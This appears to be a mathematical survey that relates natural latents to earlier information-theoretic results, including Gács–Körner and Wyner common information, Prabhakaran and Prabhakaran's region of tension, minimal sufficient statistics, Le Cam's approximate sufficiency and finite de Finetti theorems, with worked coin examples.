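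Salamatian and colleagues also replace the constraint with a penalty and maximize H(f(X1)) − λ H(f(X1)|g(X2)). With Λ = f(X1) and the best choice of g, a little algebra gives

H(Λ) − λ H(Λ|X2) = I(X1;X2) − [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + (λ − 1) H(Λ|X2) ]

Because the mutual information is fixed, maximizing the left side when λ is above 1 is the same as minimizing the mediation error plus a multiple of the redundancy error. Salamatian and colleagues were in effect searching for the best deterministic natural latent among the functions of X1, seven years before Wentworth and Lorell published the definition.

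They proved that when λ is large enough, the solution is the component label. In the noisy copy, X1 has only two values, so f either keeps X1 or is constant. Keeping X1 scores 1 − 0.469λ and a constant scores 0, so keeping X1 is better until λ reaches 2.13. With one percent replacement, the constant becomes better only at λ = 22. The optimization is hard in general. For two-valued functions, Salamatian and colleagues suggest an approximation that splits the values according to the singular vectors behind the maximal correlation. Their theorems concern coding rates and this optimization, so they give no guarantee about a latent that someone else has chosen.

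A 2020 follow-up by the same three researchers allows noise. In Yu and Tan's account, the paper maximizes I(X1;Λ) over latents that depend on X2 only through X1 and have H(Λ|X2) ≤ δ. For such latents, H(Λ|X1) can't exceed H(Λ|X2), because X2 adds no information about Λ once X1 is known. Both deterministic redundancy errors are therefore at most δ. The remaining difference is that Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition lets Λ depend on both observables at once.

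*On Conditional Correlations* (2018) connects Gács and Körner's measure to Wyner's by relaxing mediation instead. The paper defines the least information a latent must carry for the maximal correlation between X1 and X2, given the latent's value, to be at most β. This minimum is Wyner's common information at β = 0 and tends to K as β approaches 1. For the noisy copy, it is zero from β = 0.8 upward. At intermediate β the latents need not be even approximately redundant, so this is the furthest of these relaxations from the redundancy condition.

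### A neural network that looks for the common part

*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to find common parts in images, where nobody can write down the graph. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that turns each input into a random code and learns to rebuild the input from the code. The paper's version has a separate encoder for each of two views of a scene, and divides the code into a common part and a part private to each view. The ideal common code Λ carries as much information about a view as possible, subject to p(λ|x1) = p(λ|x2) for every pair of views that can occur together.

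If this constraint must hold exactly, it gives the same maximum, K, as Gács and Körner's for finite variables, although Karakasis and Saad present it as a relaxation. When two observers always assign the same probabilities to Λ, both can compute those probabilities with certainty, and Λ depends on either view only through them. One percent of noise would therefore still reduce the maximum to zero.

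Kleinman and colleagues soften the exact constraint in training by penalizing the average KL divergence between the two encoders' distributions for the common code. This penalty is closely related to stochastic redundancy. When the first encoder draws Λ from X1, the error I(Λ;X2|X1) is zero. The other error, I(Λ;X1|X2), is the average KL divergence of the first encoder's distribution from the best prediction of Λ based on X2. The second encoder can't predict Λ better than that, so the penalty is an upper bound on this error. Of these methods, this one comes closest to the loose form of redundancy, and the 2020 problem comes closest to the strict form.

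The main experiment used pairs of computer-generated images of an object in a room. The two images in a pair had the same object shape, scale and viewing angle, but the colors of the floor, wall and object varied independently. The network received no labels. The table shows how many bits about each factor the researchers could recover from each part of the code.

| Factor | Bits in the factor | Common code | Private code |
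| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | 3 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | 2 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewing angle | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| Each of the three colors | 3.32 | about 0 | 3.31 |

The separation is nearly perfect, but these images are an easy case because each one determines the shape, scale and angle exactly. The pair therefore has an exact common part of 8.9 bits, and the graph has a separate component for each of the 480 combinations. The experiment shows that the network can find such a part in high-dimensional data, but it doesn't test what the penalty does when noise joins the components. A test on short synthetic videos comes closer to testing this, because the frames change at random over time. The network's estimate of the common information between two frames generally fell as the gap between them grew, but there was no true value to compare it with.

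## Both conditions at once: perfect resolvability and the region of tension

Wyner required zero mediation error, and Gács and Körner required zero redundancy errors. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran required both of a single variable. In their 2012 paper on assisted common information, they say that Λ perfectly resolves X1 and X2 if

I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0 and H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 0

These are exactly the conditions for a deterministic natural latent with no error, and they were published thirteen years before Wentworth and Lorell's paper. A pair of variables is perfectly resolvable if some Λ resolves it.

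Whether a pair is perfectly resolvable can be checked from its table of joint probabilities alone. Both observers can compute an exact natural latent, so it is a function of the component label from the graph of possible pairs. It is also an exact mediator, so it determines that label. The two are therefore the same variable up to renaming, and the pair is perfectly resolvable exactly when X1 and X2 are independent within each component. Boege (2025), *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, gives the equivalent test that the rows and columns can be reordered so that the positive entries form separate blocks, with every row in a block a multiple of every other row in that block.

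The example with two variables that are both in {1, 2} or both in {3, 4}, all eight pairs equally likely, passes this test. It would fail if the variables occasionally fell in different blocks, or if they were dependent within a block. For example, the probabilities in the first block could change from 0.125 each to 0.15 for the two matching pairs and 0.10 for the other two. The Gács–Körner common information would still be 1 bit, but the mutual information would rise to 1.015 bits, because the variables would still be dependent given the block label.

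Wentworth and Lorell describe the exact case in nearly the same way. If an exact natural latent exists, some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent given the shared value.

### The region of tension

Most pairs are not perfectly resolvable, so Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran measure how far a pair is from it. They define the tension of the pair given Λ as three numbers:

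T(X1;X2|Λ) = ( I(Λ;X2|X1), I(Λ;X1|X2), I(X1;X2|Λ) )

The first two are the stochastic redundancy errors, for an observer of X1 and an observer of X2, and the third is the mediation error. The region of tension contains the triple of every latent over the pair, and every triple at least as large as one of these in all three coordinates.

The three errors can be plotted as a point in a room, with the two redundancy errors measured from one corner along the floor edges and the mediation error as height. A latent with no errors is at the corner. If the pair is not perfectly resolvable, the region fills the room except for a hollow around the corner, and it reaches all three edges. Choosing Λ = X2 gives a point on one floor edge, Λ = X1 gives a point on the other, and a constant Λ gives a point on the vertical edge. Any two of the errors can therefore be zero together, so detecting that a pair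 is not resolvable requires considering all three.

For the noisy copy, these are five of the points, in bits:

| Latent Λ | Redundancy error, observer of X1 | Redundancy error, observer of X2 | Mediation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| X1 itself | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| X2 itself | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Wyner's hidden bit | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0 |
| Bit that matches both coins 85% of the time | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

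The region is convex, so every point on the straight line between two of its points also belongs to it. Suppose a separate coin toss chooses between two latents, and the new latent consists of the chosen latent's value and the result of the toss. Each of its errors is then the average of the two originals' errors, weighted by the coin's probabilities. This averaging depends on including the result of the toss. The earlier mixture of X1 and X2 had a mediation error of 0.004 bits only because it did not record which variable had been copied.

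Mixing the constant, X1 and X2 in this way can reduce all three errors to 0.163 bits each. The last latent in the table reduces them to 0.090 bits each, so the surface of the region bulges toward the corner, and its three edge points give a poor idea of its shape.

The region is also closed, so it contains its boundary. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran show that a latent never needs more values than the number of pairs plus two, which is six for the two coins. The errors change continuously with the probabilities that define such a latent, so a sequence of better and better latents has a limit that is itself a latent.

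### When all three errors are zero

The corner belongs to the region exactly when the pair is perfectly resolvable. One direction is immediate, because a latent with zero deterministic errors has zero stochastic errors. For the other direction, we must show that if some noisy Λ has three zero errors, then some deterministic variable does too.

The main step is the double Markov lemma, which says that if both stochastic redundancy errors are zero, so that Λ → X1 → X2 and Λ → X2 → X1 are both Markov chains, then Λ is independent of (X1, X2) given the component label. The lemma is named after these two chains. Boege traces the name to an exercise in Csiszár and Körner's textbook on information theory, and Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran cite the exercise from the 1981 edition.

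The proof uses the same argument that showed such a Λ to be a noisy function of the component label, namely that the distribution of Λ can't change along any line of the graph. *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) presents this argument on the table of joint probabilities, where the distribution of Λ is constant along each row because one error is zero, and along each column because the other is zero.

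Now let L be the component label. Three short steps show that L mediates at least as well as Λ:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1,L;X2|Λ) ≥ I(X1;X2|L,Λ) = I(X1;X2|L)

The first equality holds because L is a function of X1. The inequality follows from the chain rule by dropping one term. The last equality holds because Λ is independent of the pair given L. If the mediation error of Λ is zero, so is that of L, and L has zero deterministic redundancy errors by construction. An exact stochastic natural latent is therefore an exact deterministic one with noise added.

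### The intersection property

The double Markov lemma also shows when the intersection rule for conditional independence holds. For a latent Λ, the rule is that if both stochastic redundancy errors are zero, then Λ is independent of the pair. If the graph of possible pairs is connected, the label is constant, so the rule's conclusion follows directly from the lemma.

This condition is weaker than the usual one, which requires every combination of values to have positive probability, but it can't be weakened further if the rule is to hold for every Λ. When the graph has two or more components, the component label breaks the rule. Each observable determines the label, so the other adds no information about it, but the label is not independent of the pair. Particular latents can still obey the rule, as in Boege's example of a fair bit independent of two coins that always match.

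When all three variables are bits, the rule fails only if X1 and X2 always agree or always disagree. So if X2 is a noisy copy of X1, with any amount of noise, a latent whose redundancy errors are both zero must be uninformative.

According to Boege, statisticians, information theorists and algebraists reached versions of the connected-graph condition independently, and an equivalent one already appears in Dawid's foundational work. A special case also appears in the natural latents literature. The post *Natural latents the math* says that zero probabilities are essential in the exact case. A commenter got stuck trying to prove this, and the reply gave a derivation based on the equality of p(x|y) and p(x|z) for all y and z that can occur together. This is the same argument as moving along rows and columns.

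Boege's paper contains another inequality that comes close to the theorem about Alice and Bob. If Λ has two zero redundancy errors and G is any other variable, then

I(Λ;X1) ≤ I(X1;X2|G) + I(Λ;G)

If G is Bob's latent and mediates exactly, the first term on the right is zero, so G must share at least as much information with Λ as X1 does. Boege uses the inequality to find conditions under which the intersection rule holds, and doesn't interpret G as anyone's model of the world. The inequality also requires redundancy errors of exactly zero, so for the noisy copy it gives only a lower bound of 0.

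### Noise does not help along the edges

The result at the origin extends to the three axes. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that, on each axis, the point of the region of tension closest to the origin is the same whether one allows stochastic latents or only deterministic ones.

Both redundancy errors are zero on the vertical edge, and the argument with L applies unchanged. The label has the smallest possible mediation error, which is the mutual information minus the Gács–Körner common information.

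The floor edges need the double Markov lemma in a different role. Suppose Λ is an exact mediator and an observer of X2 has no redundancy error, so that I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0 and I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0. These two equations are also the premise of the lemma with X1 as the latent and with X2 and Λ as the observables. The lemma then supplies a variable Λ′ that is a function of X2 and also a function of Λ, and given which X1 is independent of both. Λ′ is therefore an exact mediator that X2 determines. Its remaining error is no worse than that of Λ, because

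H(Λ′|X1) = I(Λ′;X2|X1) ≤ I(Λ;X2|X1)

The best such variable is the summary of X2 that merges two values whenever they give the same probabilities for X1, which statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic. In one of Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's examples, X1 and X2 take four values each and amount to a noisy copy in which each coin comes with a private fair bit. If the coins disagree 5% of the time, using all of X2 as the latent leaves an observer of X1 with an error of 1.286 bits. The summary drops X2's private bit and reduces the error to 0.286 bits.

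The theorem covers only latents with at least two zero errors. Wyner's hidden bit for the noisy copy lies on the floor but away from both edges, so the theorem does not apply to it. The bit's stochastic redundancy errors are 0.171 bits each and its deterministic ones are 0.298 bits each. The theorem does not determine whether some deterministic latent could have errors close to 0.171 bits.

### Gács–Körner, mutual information and Wyner

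The region puts the two classical measures of common information into one picture. The identity that links a latent's information to its three errors gives

K(X1;X2) = I(X1;X2) − (smallest mediation error with zero redundancy errors)

C(X1;X2) = I(X1;X2) + (smallest total redundancy error with zero mediation error)

The quantity subtracted in the first line is the height at which the region meets the vertical edge. The quantity added in the second is the smallest sum of the two floor coordinates among points on the floor. Neither can be negative, so

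K(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C(X1;X2)

For the noisy copy, the chain is 0 ≤ 0.531 ≤ 0.873.

If either gap is zero, so is the other. When the left gap is zero, the component label has zero mediation error, so the pair is perfectly resolvable. When the right gap is zero, some exact mediator has no redundancy error, because the region is closed and its minimum is attained. The corner then belongs to the region, so the pair is again perfectly resolvable. Since an exact natural latent also makes both gaps zero, equality holds throughout the chain exactly when such a latent exists.

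Information theorists used this fact well before anyone connected it to natural latents. The theorems in *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) depend on whether the Gács–Körner common information equals the mutual information. According to an appendix, Wyner's measure would work equally well, because both equal the mutual information only when X1 and X2 are independent given the component label.

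### Small changes in the distribution

The Gács–Körner common information can jump to zero when a distribution changes slightly. The region of tension can't jump. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran measure the change by the total variation distance ε, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of joint probabilities. If a triple belongs to the region of one pair, then adding δ(ε) to each coordinate gives a triple in the region of the other, where

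δ(ε) = 2h(ε) + ε log₂ max(|X1|, |X2|)

Here |X1| and |X2| are the numbers of values X1 and X2 can take, and h(ε) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

The proof keeps p(λ|x1,x2) fixed, so the two joint distributions of X1, X2 and Λ are also at distance ε. They can be sampled together so that their outcomes coincide except with probability ε. Knowing whether the outcomes coincide changes any conditional mutual information by at most h(ε) on each side, which accounts for the 2h(ε). When the outcomes differ, the information is at most the logarithm of the number of values.

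Two identical fair coins are perfectly resolvable, and their distance ε from a coin and its noisy copy is the flip probability. For a flip probability of 0.005, the theorem guarantees a latent whose three errors are each at most δ = 0.096 bits. Using X1 as the latent gives only one nonzero error, of 0.045 bits, which is about half the bound. For the running example, with a flip probability of 0.1, δ is 1.038 bits. This guarantee is trivial, since a constant latent already has errors of 0, 0 and 0.531 bits. The second term of δ also grows with the number of values, so the bound is weak for something like a chunk of gas unless ε is tiny.

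A later result for Gaussian variables falls outside the theorem, though it looks like a counterexample. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* finds that the best exact mediator's redundancy errors approach half a bit each as the correlation approaches 1, then drop to zero at a correlation of exactly 1. The theorem doesn't apply partly because it assumes finitely many values. Also, perfectly correlated Gaussians lie on a line that any other Gaussian pair falls on with probability zero, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is always 1, however close the correlations are.

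The continuity theorem guarantees that if one distribution has a good latent, a nearby distribution has one too. This differs from the robustness that Wentworth and Lorell claim, because it does not guarantee that Alice's latent is nearly a function of Bob's.

### Helpers, messages and the Gray–Wyner network

The region of tension is exactly the set of trade-offs in assisted common information, the problem in which a helper who sees both observers' lists sends them messages so that they can agree on a result. The two stochastic redundancy errors are the bits per draw that the helper sends to each observer, and the mediation error is the dependence per draw that the agreed result leaves unexplained.

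In the noisy copy, for example, the observers can agree on the whole list of X1 if the helper sends the observer of X2 about 0.469 bits per draw. If the helper's messages use zero bits per draw in the limit, the observers can agree on at most the Gács–Körner common information, the same as with no helper.

*Assisted Common Information: Further Results* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2011) also connected this region with the Gray–Wyner network, which has one shared and two private messages. The first coordinate of a triple becomes the number of bits per pair that the receiver of X1 gets beyond the necessary H(X1). The second is the same excess for the receiver of X2, and the third, as before, is the excess of the total transmission over H(X1,X2). Suppose the sender puts the X1 list in the shared message and sends the other receiver a private message of 0.469 bits per pair to correct it. The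 three excesses are then 0, 0.469 and 0 bits, which are the errors of the latent X1.

Gray and Wyner characterized the achievable message lengths in 1974. After this change of coordinates, their theorem describes every combination of stochastic natural latent errors that is possible over two variables. The theorem is a strong precedent for this region of possible errors, but finding the region's boundary for a given pair of variables is still hard because their formula also ranges over all possible latents.

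### What secure sampling needed

The purpose of this work was secure two-party sampling, a cryptographic problem in which Alice and Bob exchange messages to generate a pair of correlated values, one for each of them. Alice must learn no more about Bob's value than her own value reveals, and the same applies to Bob. Both follow the protocol honestly but remember everything they see.

This is easy if the pair is perfectly resolvable. Alice draws the value of the exact natural latent and sends it to Bob, and each of them privately draws their own variable given that value. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that these are the only pairs that two parties can sample securely from scratch, even if the protocol is allowed a vanishingly small error. The noisy copy therefore can't be sampled this way. If Alice flips a coin and tells Bob the result, Bob can add the noise himself, but he then knows Alice's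 coin exactly, whereas his own coin should leave him with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it.

For any other pair, the parties need a setup, meaning correlated values they received in advance, such as a supply of draws from a different pair. The region of tension helps bound how many samples of the target they can get from each draw of the setup, because the region can only expand toward the corner as the protocol runs. When Alice sends a message, both parties know it, so adding the message to any latent increases none of the three errors. The regions of independent pairs also add, so the region for a million independent noisy copies is the region for one copy scaled by a million.

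So if the parties can get r target samples per draw of the setup, the setup's region must lie inside the target's region scaled by r. Stefan Wolf and Jürg Wullschleger had earlier derived limits from three separate numbers, which turn out to mark where the region meets the three edges. In an example that Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran built to show the difference, the limit from those numbers is 1.930 samples per draw, but a single point on the floor of the region lowers it to 0.551.

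Their more natural example uses oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two messages and a receiver gets one of them without the sender learning which. The setup consists of two such transfers of L-bit strings, one in each direction, and the target is the same with single bits. Longer strings give no advantage, because the rate is limited to 1 for every L, although the three edge numbers alone give a limit of (1 + L)/2, which grows with L. The limit of 1 comes from the latent that consists of both parties' choices and the two strings they received. This latent is an exact mediator, and each party lacks only the other's choice, so its errors are 1, 1 and 0 bits for every L. The same triple lies on the boundary of the target's region, so the rate cannot exceed 1.

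In Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's work, Alice and Bob each see one of the two variables. In Wentworth and Lorell's paper, they each have a model of both, and the question is whether one model's latent is a function of the other's. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's theorems concern the errors that some latent can achieve, not how two people's latents over the same pair are related. The theorems cover the deterministic errors H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) only where these equal a stochastic error or are zero, so they don't bound, even up to a constant factor, how much error is added by removing noise from a latent away from the edges. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran left the case of more than two parties open, while Wentworth and Lorell's definition allows any number of observables.

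## Sufficient statistics and de Finetti's theorem

Ronald Fisher introduced sufficient statistics in the early 1920s to work out how much of the data a statistician can discard without losing information about the quantity of interest. Suppose someone flips a coin three times to learn p, its probability of landing heads. The sequences HHT, HTH and THH each have probability p²(1 − p). Given that there were two heads, each sequence therefore has probability 1/3 whatever p is, so learning the order would not help them estimate p.

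A statistic is any function T of the data X. It is sufficient for a parameter θ if the distribution of X given T is the same for every value of θ. In Fisher's theory, θ is a fixed unknown number with no probability distribution. A Bayesian gives θ a distribution, and sufficiency then becomes conditional independence:

I(X;θ|T) = 0

In other words, T mediates between the data and the parameter.

The same data can have many sufficient statistics. The full record of the three flips is sufficient for p, and so is the first flip together with the number of heads. In 1950 Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé studied the minimal sufficient statistic, which is a function of every other sufficient statistic. To find it, they put two data sets in the same class when the ratio of their probabilities does not depend on θ. HHT and THH are in the same class because their ratio is 1 for every p, while HHT and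 HTT are in different classes because their ratio is p/(1 − p). The eight possible sequences fall into four classes, one for each number of heads.

### Another variable in place of the parameter

The definition of a natural latent has no parameter, so to use sufficiency we let X2 take the place of θ and look for a function of X1 that keeps everything X1 reveals about X2. Wolf and Wullschleger did this in 2004 for problems in cryptography, and named the coarsest such function the dependent part of X1 with respect to X2. In *Trimming the Independent Fat* (2022), James, Mahoney and Crutchfield define the same variable as the lowest-entropy function V of X1 with I(X1;X2|V) = 0. We call it S1, and call the corresponding function of X2 S2.

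As before, S1 merges two values of X1 exactly when they give the same distribution over X2, so we can identify S1 with the distribution p(X2|X1 = x1). If V is any function of X1 that mediates between X1 and X2, then p(x2|x1) = p(x2|v), so V determines this distribution and therefore S1.

James and colleagues prove that one can replace both variables at once without losing any mutual information:

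I(S1;S2) = I(X1;X2)

Their proof goes through the 15 regions of a Venn diagram for four variables, but there is a shorter one. Replacing X1 with S1 loses no information about X2, so I(X1;X2) = I(S1;X2). Replacing X2 with S2 loses no information about X1, and therefore none about S1, which is a function of X1. So I(S1;X2) = I(S1;S2).

They apply the result to processes that unfold in time, with X1 as the whole past and X2 as the whole future. They also conjecture that the replacement leaves the Gács–Körner and Wyner common information unchanged for any number of variables. This is not hard to check for two variables. S1 determines which values of X2 are possible, so it determines the component label. Given S1 and S2, the rest of X1 and the rest of X2 are independent noise, which a mediator can ignore. A search for a natural latent can therefore begin by discarding everything in X1 and X2 except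 S1 and S2.

### When the two summaries coincide

These summaries give an exact test. A natural latent with no error exists if and only if S1 and S2 determine each other.

Suppose first that S1 and S2 determine each other. S1 is a function of X1 and mediates between X1 and X2. X2 determines S2, which determines S1, so S1 is also a function of X2. S1 is therefore an exact natural latent.

Now suppose that Λ is an exact natural latent. Λ is a mediator and a function of X1, so it determines S1. Λ is also the component label up to renaming, and S1 determines that label, so S1 and Λ are the same variable up to renaming. The same argument applies to S2, so S1 and S2 determine each other.

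The first half of the proof assumes only that X2 determines S1. An exact natural latent therefore exists whenever H(S1|X2) = 0 and, by symmetry, whenever H(S2|X1) = 0. *Quantifying the Leakage of Quantum Protocols for Classical Two-Party Cryptography* (2015) credits Wullschleger and Wolf with showing that these two entropies are either both zero or both positive. Wolf and Wullschleger also used them, along with a third quantity, to set limits on secure sampling.

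Heads and tails on X1 give different probabilities for X2, so S1 is X1, and likewise S2 is X2. The noisy copy fails the test because neither coin determines the other.

The test works better on the earlier pair whose values always fall in the same block, {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The values 1 and 2 of X1 give the same probabilities for X2, as do 3 and 4, so S1 is the block containing X1, and S2 is the same block.

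However, this agreement disappears if we change the probabilities even slightly. The earlier alteration makes matching pairs in the first block more likely than the others (0.15 against 0.10). The values 1 and 2 now give different probabilities for X2, so S1 and S2 must distinguish them, and knowing S2 leaves 0.485 bits of uncertainty about S1. As the alteration shrinks toward zero, this uncertainty rises toward 0.5 bits, and it drops to zero only when the alteration is exactly zero. The block label remains a good latent because both observers can compute it and, even with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10, it leaves only 0.015 bits of dependence unexplained. Minimal sufficient statistics are as brittle as the Gács–Körner common information, but a little noise makes them too fine, whereas it makes the common part too coarse.

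### Le Cam's approximate sufficiency

Lucien Le Cam published a theory of approximately sufficient statistics in 1964. A statistic T is sufficient to within δ if a person who knows T but not θ can generate artificial data whose distribution is, for every θ, within δ of the real one in total variation distance. For the number of heads in three coin flips, δ is zero, because the person can put that many heads and the remaining tails in a random order.

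The definition implies that, if the loss from a decision is always between 0 and 1, any method of deciding from the full data has a counterpart that uses only T and has an average loss at most δ higher. The counterpart applies the same method to the artificial data.

In the altered block example, X2 again plays the role of θ. A person who knows only the block picks one of its two values of X1 at random. In the first block, the real probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the random pick gives 0.5 and 0.5, so δ is 0.1. As the alteration shrinks, δ goes smoothly to zero, whereas the minimal sufficient statistic does not change smoothly.

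The mediation error measures nearly the same thing. If Λ is a function of X1, then

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) − I(Λ;X2)

which is the information about X2 that is lost when Λ replaces X1. A mediation error of ε bits also limits the distance between real and artificial data to 0.59√ε, averaged over the values of X2. In the example, this limit is 0.07 and the true average is 0.05. Le Cam's δ is stricter because it covers the worst value of θ rather than the average.

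So a theory of approximate mediation existed long before natural latents, at least for latents that are functions of the data. Le Cam's theory doesn't include a second observer who must be able to compute the same statistic. That requirement can force the statistic to be coarser, and so further from sufficient. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a million flips of the same coin, whose bias is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Alice can drop the last digit of her number of heads and still have a statistic that is sufficient to within 0.004, because someone else could choose the digit at random and shuffle the flips. But Bob's number of heads will typically differ from hers by several hundred. To agree reliably, they must round their counts to units much larger than a thousand, which discards information about the bias.

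### A latent that follows from symmetry

Fisher and Le Cam took the parameter as given, but Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s how to derive one from predictions alone. His theorem concerns exchangeable sequences, in which reordering the terms doesn't change the probabilities. Someone who flips an unfamiliar coin might think that HHT, HTH and THH are equally likely without having any view about what a coin's bias is.

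Let Y1, Y2, ... be an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones. De Finetti proved that there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

P(y1, ..., yn) = ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dμ(p)

where s is the number of ones among y1, ..., yn. These are the predictions of a person who believes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias p and whose prior distribution for p is μ. As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, recount, many statisticians have taken this as a justification of the subjective view of probability, since it derives the unknown parameter and its prior from a judgment about order. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem to much more general kinds of observation. For a die, the latent is the list of its six probabilities.

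An observer can also compute the latent from the data. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem*, point out that the proportion of ones in an infinite exchangeable sequence converges with probability 1 to a limit Λ, which has distribution μ. Let X1 be all the odd-numbered terms and X2 all the even-numbered terms.

- Mediation holds because, given Λ = p, all the terms are independent flips of a coin with bias p, so the two halves are independent.
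- Redundancy holds because, by the law of large numbers, the proportion of ones within either half also converges to p, so each half alone determines Λ.

De Finetti's latent is therefore an exact natural latent over the two halves, and over any other split into two infinite parts. It also passes the test with S1 and S2. Given all of X1, the prediction for X2 is an infinite series of flips with bias p, so S1 amounts to p, and so does S2.

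Alice and Bob generally need infinite sequences to have an exact common part. With finite batches, every combination of results has some probability unless the coin is certain to be two-headed or two-tailed. With infinite halves, a pair of sequences with different limiting proportions has probability zero.

De Finetti's theorem already gives a result similar in form to the one Wentworth and Lorell wanted, because two people who make the same predictions about an infinite exchangeable sequence must have the same μ and can compute the same limiting proportion. It relies on a strong symmetry assumption, whereas the general uniqueness argument for natural latents needs only mediation and redundancy.

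### Finite exchangeable sequences

De Finetti's representation can fail for a finite sequence. In a counterexample that Persi Diaconis gave in 1977, two coins always show one head and one tail, and each order has probability 1/2. The pair is exchangeable, but it is not a mixture of independent flips with a shared probability of heads. Such a mixture never gives two heads only if that probability is always 0, and then both coins would always show tails.

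X1 is nevertheless an exact natural latent for this pair, because each coin determines the other. Given X1, the two coins are independent, as mediation requires, but they have different distributions, which de Finetti's representation does not allow.

The two coins behave like two draws without replacement from an urn with one red and one black ball. Every finite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of draws without replacement from urns, because all orders are equally likely once the urn's contents are known. A mixture of independent flips corresponds to drawing with replacement. We can therefore find how nearly de Finetti's theorem holds for the first k terms of an exchangeable sequence of length n by comparing k draws with and without replacement from an urn of n balls.

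Diaconis and David Freedman answered this in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). If each term has c possible values, the distribution of the first k terms is within ck/n of some mixture of independent and identically distributed terms, in total variation distance. Whatever the number of values, the distance is at most k(k − 1)/(2n). (Their published bounds are twice as large because they do not halve the sum of absolute differences.) The worst case for the second bound is an urn of n different balls, where drawing with replacement differs from drawing without it only if the same ball is drawn twice, as in the birthday problem. With 23 people and 365 possible birthdays, the chance of a repeat is 0.507, and the bound is 0.693. Diaconis and Freedman also gave examples showing that no bound can shrink faster than k/n for a fixed number of values, or than k²/n in general.

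Recent work measures the distance by KL divergence, as Wentworth and Lorell do for their diagrams. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis published the first such proof in 2021, for sequences of zeros and ones. They condition on the total number of ones among all n terms and show that, given this total, any one of the first k terms shares at most 5k log₂ n / (n − k) bits of information with the terms that follow it in that group. Adding these up bounds the divergence of the k terms from independent flips, and averaging over the possible totals then gives the theorem. The averaged divergence is the mediation error when the k terms are the observables and the total is the latent, so it measures how much of the dependence among those terms the total leaves unexplained.

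*Information in probability* (Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, 2022) extended the approach to any finite set of values, but its bound shrinks more slowly as n grows.

*A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, 2023) uses a different latent, made of other observations. Suppose we set aside the first k terms and reveal the later ones one at a time. The information that the first k terms share with the later ones is at most the entropy of the first k. If there are many later terms, most of them must therefore add very little information about the first k beyond what the terms revealed before them gave. By exchangeability, the next term to be revealed is interchangeable with one of the first k. So there is a stopping point at which the first k terms are nearly independent of one another, given what has been revealed. An observer who hasn't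 seen the first k terms can compute this latent exactly, so the proof combines mediation with part of what redundancy requires.

Two more bounds appeared in 2024. Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement*, used an urn inequality that A. J. Stam proved in 1978. Their bound shrinks at the best possible rate, k²/n², but grows with the number of values each variable can take. Gavalakis and colleagues then found a bound that doesn't depend on that number. The table gives every bound except the 2022 one, with its value for the first 10 of 1,000 exchangeable coin flips.

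| Result | Possible values of each term | Bound on the divergence, in bits | 10 flips out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, 2021 | 2 | 5k² log₂ n / (n − k) | 5.03 |
| Berta and colleagues, 2023 | Any discrete set | k(k − 1) H(Y1) / (2(n − k + 1)) | 0.045 |
| Johnson and colleagues, 2024 | c | 1.443 (c − 1) k(k − 1) / (2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)) | 0.00007 |
| Gavalakis and colleagues, 2024 | Any | 1.443 k(k − 1) / (2(n − k + 1)) | 0.066 |

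The 2021 bound is nearly useless at this size, since ten flips contain at most 10 bits. The bound of Johnson and colleagues improves on the 1980 result here, as it implies a total variation distance of at most 0.005, compared with ck/n = 0.02.

All of these theorems assume that the full sequence of n terms is exactly exchangeable, and they are approximate only because the sequence is finite. None covers a sequence that is slightly sensitive to order, and none compares two different latents for the same data.

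### Latents that survive the loss of any finite set

Exchangeability is a poor assumption for an exam, because some questions are harder than others. Psychologists who study tests still want to explain the answers with a single hidden quantity, the pupil's ability. The answers must be independent given the ability, and a higher ability must never make a higher score on any question less likely. For an infinite sequence of questions, *A characterization of monotone unidimensional latent variable models* (Ellis and Junker, 1997) gives two conditions on the answers alone that are together necessary and sufficient for a useful latent of this kind.

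- Conditional association: given any information about some of the answers, any two scores that can only rise as the other answers improve are never negatively correlated.
- Vanishing conditional dependence: the answers to any finite set of questions become independent as one conditions on more and more of the remaining answers.

The latent is unique up to an order-preserving rescaling. Ellis and Junker compare their result with de Finetti's theorem, which uses exchangeability to justify a latent, and say that theirs rests on intuitions about "positive association and redundancy between observations".

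This redundancy is tail-measurability. A latent is tail-measurable if one can still estimate it to any desired accuracy after removing any finite set of observations. Wentworth and Lorell describe the redundancy of a die's bias similarly, noting that any 999 of 1,000 rolls give about the same estimate.

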